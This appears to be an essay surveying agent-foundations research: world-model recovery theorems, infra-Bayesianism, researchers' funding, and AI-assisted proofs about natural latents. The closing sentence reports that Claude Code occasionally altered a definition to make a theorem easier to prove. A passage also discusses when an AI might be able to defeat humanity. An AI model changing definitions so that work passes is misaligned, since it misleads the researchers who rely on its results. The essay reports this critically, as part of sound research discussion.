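Few engineers would train a robot to reach the roof at most 30 times in 100. Richens and colleagues reply that their general class of goals includes following instructions, and that other sets of simple tasks probably lead to the same result. They add that the proof needs only a small set of goals. But that set consists of direct questions about each transition probability, so assuming an agent does well on them comes close to assuming the conclusion. Asking every question would also take a long time. The environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transitions, so 100 trials per goal would mean about 200,000 separate goals.

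Cifuentes makes the goals somewhat less artificial. A vast number of different sequences satisfy an original goal such as "at most 30 times in 100", whereas Cifuentes needs only goals with two alternatives, such as "reach the roof on the first attempt, or miss it three times in a row". If *p* is 0.3, the chance of three misses is 0.7³, or 34%, so an optimal robot tries for the misses. The chance of four misses is only 24%, so if the goal requires four, the robot tries for the roof. From these two choices alone, we can infer that *p* is between 0.276 and 0.318. For a deterministic agent, the error shrinks almost in proportion to 1/*n* as the sequences get longer, much faster than 1/√*n*.

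Cifuentes belongs to Dovetail, the research group that works on the agent structure problem. Harwood, Faustino and Altair, who also work with the group, took a different approach in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026). They called the goals in the DeepMind proof unnatural and asked how much we can learn about an environment from a policy that is optimal for a single ordinary reward.

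Their answer is exactly

number of states × log₂(number of actions)

bits, if every environment was equally likely beforehand and the reward isn't the same in every state. The proof uses symmetry. Swapping the effects of two actions turns an environment where one policy is best into an environment where another is best, so each policy is optimal in an equal share of environments. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 5²⁰ policies, and learning which is optimal gives about 46 bits. A full description of the environment needs 1,900 independent probabilities, so the policy reveals only a small part of it.

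This is a more realistic assumption about training, and it leads to a much weaker conclusion. Writing down the policy also takes exactly 46 bits, so the theorem doesn't show that the agent contains anything besides its policy. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form of any internal model.

Tasks described in words are closer to how people use language models. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026), Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Richens, considered agents that can carry out instructions such as "pick up the red block" in many different situations. They proved that such agents must have a partial world model, which predicts the results of the relevant actions but not everything else. This fits real agents better than a complete list of transition probabilities.

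They also used language models to plan for a simulated robot arm on a table. The language model first picked out the actions possible in the current situation, then predicted their results. This narrowed the search for a plan and earned higher rewards than having it predict the result of every action. The experiment shows that partial models are useful for planning, but it doesn't test the theorem's subject, which is whether we can infer what a language model knows from how well it performs.

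### Where is the model, and what is it for?

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for many different things, and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing one. The recovery theorems use the term in this broad sense and apply to any agent that performs well enough, whatever its design. We could therefore recover the transition probabilities even from a large enough lookup table, so the theorems don't solve the agent structure problem. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

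Cifuentes's theorem on partial observability implies that we can recover the transition probabilities from a successful agent even in the extreme case where every state looks the same to it. The goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without knowing it has done so. Since there is no deadline, moving at random is as good as any other way of getting around, and the agent needs to know the probabilities only for its first move. If the goals referred to observations, an agent that always saw the same thing could be optimal without knowing the probabilities. Cifuentes adds that the theorem might also fail if the agent had a deadline.

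Evidence about where an agent stores a model has to come from inside the agent. Richens and Everitt describe an earlier experiment in which researchers trained a GPT model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and found a representation of the board in the network's internal activity. When the researchers altered this representation, the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. This shows that the network uses the representation, which nobody could have concluded from its moves alone. But the finding is about one network, whereas the recovery theorems cover every agent that meets their conditions.

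Even a perfect list of transition probabilities omits some facts about cause and effect. Suppose an agent can open one of two doors, and each has a prize behind it half the time. In the first case, a coin toss puts prizes behind both doors or neither, and in the second, it decides which door gets the only prize. The agent's chance of winning is 1/2 in both cases, whichever door it opens. But if it opens the left door and wins, the right door would also have won in the first case and would have lost in the second. Nayebi uses an example with this structure to prove that recovering the effects of actions doesn't, in general, recover counterfactuals. None of these theorems addresses MIRI's question about counterfactuals, which concerned programs with only one possible output.

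Nayebi also stresses that no theorem of this kind can imply that an agent must make distinctions its tasks never test. To show that an agent must understand human preferences, for example, someone would have to find tasks it couldn't do well without that understanding, and then show that it does them well.

We can infer even less from the theorems about an agent's own goals. Richens and colleagues compare their method with two older ones. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a world model and a policy. Their method infers the world model from a policy and a goal, so it takes the goal as given. Knowing the model doesn't narrow down the goal either, since Richens and Everitt proved that an agent can use the same causal model to pursue any utility function that depends on the environment's variables.

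Richens and colleagues hope that engineers will be able to extract models from capable agents and use them to check whether plans are safe. Such models could help people foresee what a plan would do, but the method relies on an agent that tries to achieve whatever goal it is given. A robot that answers every question about the lift correctly might behave in any way when nobody has given it a goal.

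## Do the theorems answer the criticism, or move it to relevance?

The recovery theorems take an agent's goal as given. Kosoy's 2023 status report on the learning-theoretic agenda included the conjecture that, roughly, the behaviour of a sufficiently intelligent agent fits only one goal, apart from changes of scale. A reader refuted it in the comments.

### The refuted conjecture

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann had argued that behaviour alone can't reveal what an agent wants, because any behaviour is perfect for an agent whose goal is to behave exactly that way. Kosoy disagreed and offered the conjecture as part of a reply.

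The reader asked whether stretching the scale unevenly, say by squaring every utility, would leave the agent's best policy unchanged. Kosoy answered that it wouldn't, because uneven stretching changes the average value of uncertain outcomes. The reader also objected that a program that plays Go could assign a utility of −1.01 instead of −1 to some bizarre position it will never reach. Its winning strategy would stay the same, so its behaviour would fit both goals. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture was "obviously false" as stated and gave a cleaner counterexample, in which the goal changes only after an action the agent never takes.

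Kosoy suggested some repairs, and the reader also found a counterexample to a weaker version, in which the goals have to match only near the agent's actual behaviour. It uses two goals that reward an agent for repeating one action. After *n* repetitions, one goal is worth 1 − 1/2ⁿ and the other 1 − 1/3ⁿ. Both favour repeating the action forever, but no change of units turns one into the other. The reader acknowledged that such a simple agent might not count as highly intelligent, and suspected that counterexamples existed for cleverer agents but couldn't construct one.

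In another exchange, the reader wrongly disputed Kosoy's claim that every computable utility function is continuous, meaning that events far enough in the future hardly affect it. The reader proposed a function that depends on whether the digit 2 ever appears in an endless sequence, but then agreed with Kosoy that no program can compute it, since a program that has read a million digits without finding a 2 can't rule out finding one later.

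So people who initially disagreed could settle who was right, which critics had said was hard to do in this field. The episode also shows that precision guarantees little. The main statement of the agenda included a conjecture with a two-line counterexample, and Kosoy's plan for an AI that infers its user's goals would have benefited if the conjecture had been true.

### Who else has checked the work?

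The best outside check on infra-Bayesianism comes from peer review at the Conference on Learning Theory, which published Appel and Kosoy's general regret bounds in its 2025 proceedings and lists Kosoy's *Ambiguous Online Learning* in its 2026 program. Reviewers there judge whether a result is sound and interesting to learning theorists, not whether it helps align an AI.

The original posts on infra-Bayesianism have had much less scrutiny. David Matolcsi, who studied the theory for three months during a research fellowship, reported in 2023 that, by Kosoy's count, only three people fully understood the posts. Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* has since re-proved some of the basic results in more detail and in a simpler setting.

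The main check on finite factored sets is Mayer's separate proof of the fundamental theorem. Google DeepMind's two world-model theorems appeared at major machine-learning conferences, and Cifuentes and Nayebi have extended them. Among the older selection theorems, *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) proved the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, though nobody had doubted the theorem. *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*, a proposal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, offered to do the same for work by Kosoy, Wentworth and others. It sought at least $7,000 and received no bids.

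There is little sign that researchers outside AI safety use any of the three agendas' own theorems. Appel and Kosoy built on Foster's mainstream theory, but their work does not seem to have influenced mainstream theory so far. This could change, because Kosoy is now doing a doctorate on the same research in Shay Moran's learning theory group at the Technion.

### Staff and money

The group behind most of the infra-Bayesian theorems, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, consists of Kosoy and Appel. It spent about $400,000 in the year before Kosoy asked donors on Manifund to fund a third researcher, a request that raised nothing. Kosoy has said that the agenda has more problems ready to work on than people able to work on them.

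MIRI, where the field began, no longer has an agent foundations team. In 2024 it announced that it had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time and would now prioritize persuading the public and governments to halt frontier AI development. MIRI said the team "parted ways" with it at the end of that June to continue as independent researchers. Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had eliminated the team. He had found no new funding by August.

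Demski, Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat are working together again, on Resolution's new agent foundations team with Kaarel Hänni and Jeremy Gillen, according to Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*. Resolution is a nonprofit founded by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a group that studies the mathematics of neural networks. It received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's agenda coolly in 2016, but the grant is weak evidence that the funder has changed its mind about agent foundations, because it funds all of Resolution's work and agent foundations is only one of many areas.

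### Will real AI be close enough to the ideal?

In a 2023 review, Matolcsi found many definitions and conjectures in infra-Bayesianism, but very few desirable properties that had been proved for infra-Bayesian agents and couldn't be proved for AIXI. Matolcsi thought the output was impressive for two people working on hard problems for a few years, but advised newcomers to try inventing their own theory first.

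In a separate discussion, Matolcsi distinguished internal results, which are about a theory's own objects, from external ones, which answer questions people already had. Complex analysis has many beautiful internal theorems, but it earned its standing by also answering external questions, such as how prime numbers are distributed. Matolcsi counted the bandit theorems as internal, but the theorem about Newcomb's problem as external, because someone who had never heard of infra-Bayesianism might ask how a learner could come to take one box.

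Kosoy replied that where the line falls depends on the original question. If the question is how to build a mathematical theory of agents, Kosoy argued, bounds for bandits are a necessary step towards stronger ones, and a strong enough regret bound would itself be evidence that an algorithm was close to general intelligence. That's a fair reply, but most of what Kosoy and colleagues have proved since 2023 is also about bandits and prediction, so the stronger bounds needed for the external results have yet to be proved.

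Matolcsi also doubted that even a finished theory would help, but gave its supporters' best example. We can't predict Garry Kasparov's response to an opening trap by studying his neurons, but we can prove that a perfect chess player wouldn't fall for it, and Kasparov is close enough to perfect that he won't either. Similarly, we might be able to use a theorem about ideal agents to predict what a powerful AI would do.

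The theorems' relevance depends on how close the AI is to an ideal agent. Matolcsi guessed that the first AI able to defeat humanity might be about as capable as Napoleon and the physicist Edward Teller combined, and also able to copy itself. Napoleon had goals, pursued them fairly consistently and sometimes changed his mind when he saw new evidence. But a better grasp of the difference between Bayesian and infra-Bayesian decision-making wouldn't have helped the British generals predict his movements, or helped his schoolteacher raise him to be a peaceful citizen. Matolcsi expected the first transformative AI to be a similar but stranger jumble of rules of thumb.

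This argument works only if the first dangerous systems are far from ideal, and far enough that theorems about ideal agents are useless. The second premise is doubtful, since a theorem can establish a general tendency without predicting particular moves. The analogy also leaves out the control that developers, unlike teachers, have over how the pupil learns. If someone could design an AI around a learning algorithm with proven guarantees, the theorems would apply to it directly, whether or not other AIs resembled the ideal.

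Matolcsi anticipated this reply, arguing that opaque training would probably produce transformative AI before anyone found a design they understood. The argument therefore depends on timing, and it looks stronger now than in 2023 because deep learning has advanced quickly, while the best polynomial-time algorithm with infra-Bayesian guarantees handles only a narrow class of bandit problems.

There is a little evidence about how far today's systems are from the ideal. One researcher in the field predicted that language models would do reasonably well, without extra training, on sequences generated by random programs, the kind of data on which Solomonoff induction is the ideal predictor, and reports that they do. This is at least the right kind of reply to a critic in the same discussion, who had complained that agent foundations never produces testable predictions about real systems. But the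 result is about prediction, so it doesn't address the worry of Napoleon's teacher, which was about goals.

### What should a theory start from?

Kosoy argues that any basic feature of intelligent agency that we don't understand is a danger. If an AI lacks the feature, it's probably too weak to protect humanity from other AIs. If it has the feature without our knowing why, it's probably misaligned, because few possible goals are good for us and a large unexplained factor is likely to make us miss them. In *Vanessa Kosoy’s Shortform*, Kosoy says the evidence that a superintelligent AI was aligned would be detailed mathematical theory, with experiments and other sciences confirming its assumptions.

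The weak step is the claim that an AI we don't understand will probably be misaligned. Engineers often build things that work before anyone can explain them, and people still dispute how small the target is. Even if the whole argument is right, it is only a reason to want some theory of agents. It gives no particular reason to expect that infra-Bayesianism will become the right one, or that it will do so in time. Kosoy concedes the point about time, and wrote in 2023 that most of the work was still to come. Marcus Ogren, who is married to Kosoy, makes a more modest case that an unfinished theory could still reveal pitfalls and supply parts for other alignment methods. That is easier to believe, but it doesn't include the guarantee that a finished theory was meant to provide.

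Wentworth's case depends on the idea that we can't choose how to describe an agent's goals and beliefs. One commenter on the selection theorems proposal preferred to decide first what we want from a description, such as an easy way to compare how two models rate the same future, and then build an AI that provides it. Wentworth replied that a description that doesn't suit the system will mislead us. Suppose a forecasting program expects a parcel on either Monday or Friday. If we ask for a single best estimate, we get Wednesday, when the parcel almost certainly won't come. Wentworth thinks utility functions may fit humans just as badly, and hopes that studying what evolution selected for will reveal what fits better.

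That warning seems right, but the programme also needs selection to give agents a definite structure that theorems can identify. Evolution and training might instead produce many different structures that work about equally well. The theorems proved so far mostly determine what information an agent has, which isn't enough to work out what it values. In *The Plan* (2025), an update on this research, Wentworth's group says it's still looking for its next foothold.

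Other theorists would begin with the systems that companies build. Resolution observes that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet affected deep learning at the frontier, and thinks superintelligence could arrive within a few years. Its approaches include studying how training shapes a neural network, and trying to prove that a training method, such as having AIs debate each other in front of a judge, makes unsafe behaviour sufficiently rare if training goes on long enough.

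Resolution plans to assume that training has certain properties and then bring practice as close to those assumptions as it can, so these proofs won't be directly about neural networks. It accepts that the assumptions may not strictly hold. That leaves the same sort of gap between theorems and real systems that Matolcsi found in infra-Bayesianism, though it may well be narrower. Resolution also admits that developers might learn from a theory of training which settings to adjust, but not what values to choose. Deciding what counts as good behaviour for a very capable agent is closer to the subject of agent foundations, which may be why Resolution has hired people to work on both.

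### When AI can do the proving

On 1 August, Willison (2026) described in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* how an OpenAI model had solved ten problems for less than $2,000 each. Their main questions had seen no progress for at least a decade. This helps any agenda that has already stated its problems exactly. Someone could ask an AI today whether Appel and Kosoy's bound for robust Markov decision processes can be matched in polynomial time, or whether a program can always work out which time orders follow from a list of orthogonalities. Nobody could ask it to prove the theorem Altair hopes for about agent structure, because "degree of agent structure" has no definition.

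In infra-Bayesianism, the AI model GPT-6 Astra improved the regret bound of Kosoy and Pathak's efficient learner. There seems to be no similar result from AI for finite factored sets. The most revealing case comes from Wentworth's later work with David Lorell on *natural latents*, summaries that capture everything two observations have in common.

*$500 bounty problem*, the post that announced a prize for proving the conjecture, gives an example with coins. Someone picks a coin labelled with its exact bias, tosses it 200 times and counts the heads, then tosses the same coin another 200 times and counts again. The label is approximately a *stochastic* natural latent, because neither count helps us predict the other once we know the label, and we can estimate the bias about equally well from either count. It isn't a *deterministic* one, because we can't determine the exact bias from 200 tosses.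 But we can usually tell from either count whether the bias is above one half, so that cruder summary is approximately deterministic.

Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a good stochastic latent Λ exists for observations *X* and *Y*, there is also a deterministic latent Γ that is nearly as good. In the form that Lorell later proved, the claim is that

*I*(*X*; *Y* | Γ) + *H*(Γ | *X*) + *H*(Γ | *Y*) ≤ *C* × [*I*(*X*; *Y* | Λ) + *I*(Λ; *X* | *Y*) + *I*(Λ; *Y* | *X*)]

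for some constant *C* that works in every case. Here *I* measures how much two variables reveal about each other once we know the third, and *H* measures how uncertain we still are about Γ after seeing one observation. All of these terms are zero for perfect latents.

After four months' work, Wentworth and Lorell published a proof with a constant of 9. Gillen and Harwood found an error in it. According to a notice now at the top of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, the step was invalid and Wentworth and Lorell couldn't repair it. About a year later, Lorell spent a month working with language models and obtained a proof in Lean with a constant of 1,771. Readers then used AI models to lower the constant to 698, then 517, then 96, and eventually below 7. One reader also showed by computer that it has to be more than 2.

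Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the formal statement means what its author intended. Another researcher, who had already formalized the conjecture without AI, provided a good check on this by connecting Lorell's proof to that version.

It is less clear what anyone learned from the proof. Lorell found it too ugly to write out in ordinary prose, and hoped that a proof with a nearly optimal constant would explain more. One participant admitted to using many tokens on the problem, though they did not think it especially important to Wentworth's wider research.

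AI also helped to rule out a stronger theorem that the same participant wanted, in which the deterministic summary must leave *X* and *Y* no more dependent than the stochastic one does. A reader got a counterexample from Claude Opus 5. Suppose *X* is a fair coin toss and *Y* usually matches it. A stochastic summary can reveal *X* 1% of the time and otherwise reveal nothing, which removes 1% of the dependence and adds a small error. A deterministic summary follows a fixed rule, so it can't reveal *X* only 1% of the time. To remove any of the dependence, its error must be at least 100 times as large, and this ratio grows without limit as the 1% is reduced towards zero. The participant accepted the counterexample and began looking for a weaker version of the theorem.

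Finding such a counterexample is easier than knowing which theorem would matter if it were true. Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and says AI systems don't yet have as much taste for this as the best human researchers. The Lean proposal on Manifund similarly says that theoretical AI safety mainly lacks good definitions and conjectures. We don't even have a good mathematical definition of a safe AI. The plan was to write every definition and theorem statement by hand and leave only the proofs to AI, because Claude Code had occasionally changed a definition to make a theorem easier to prove.
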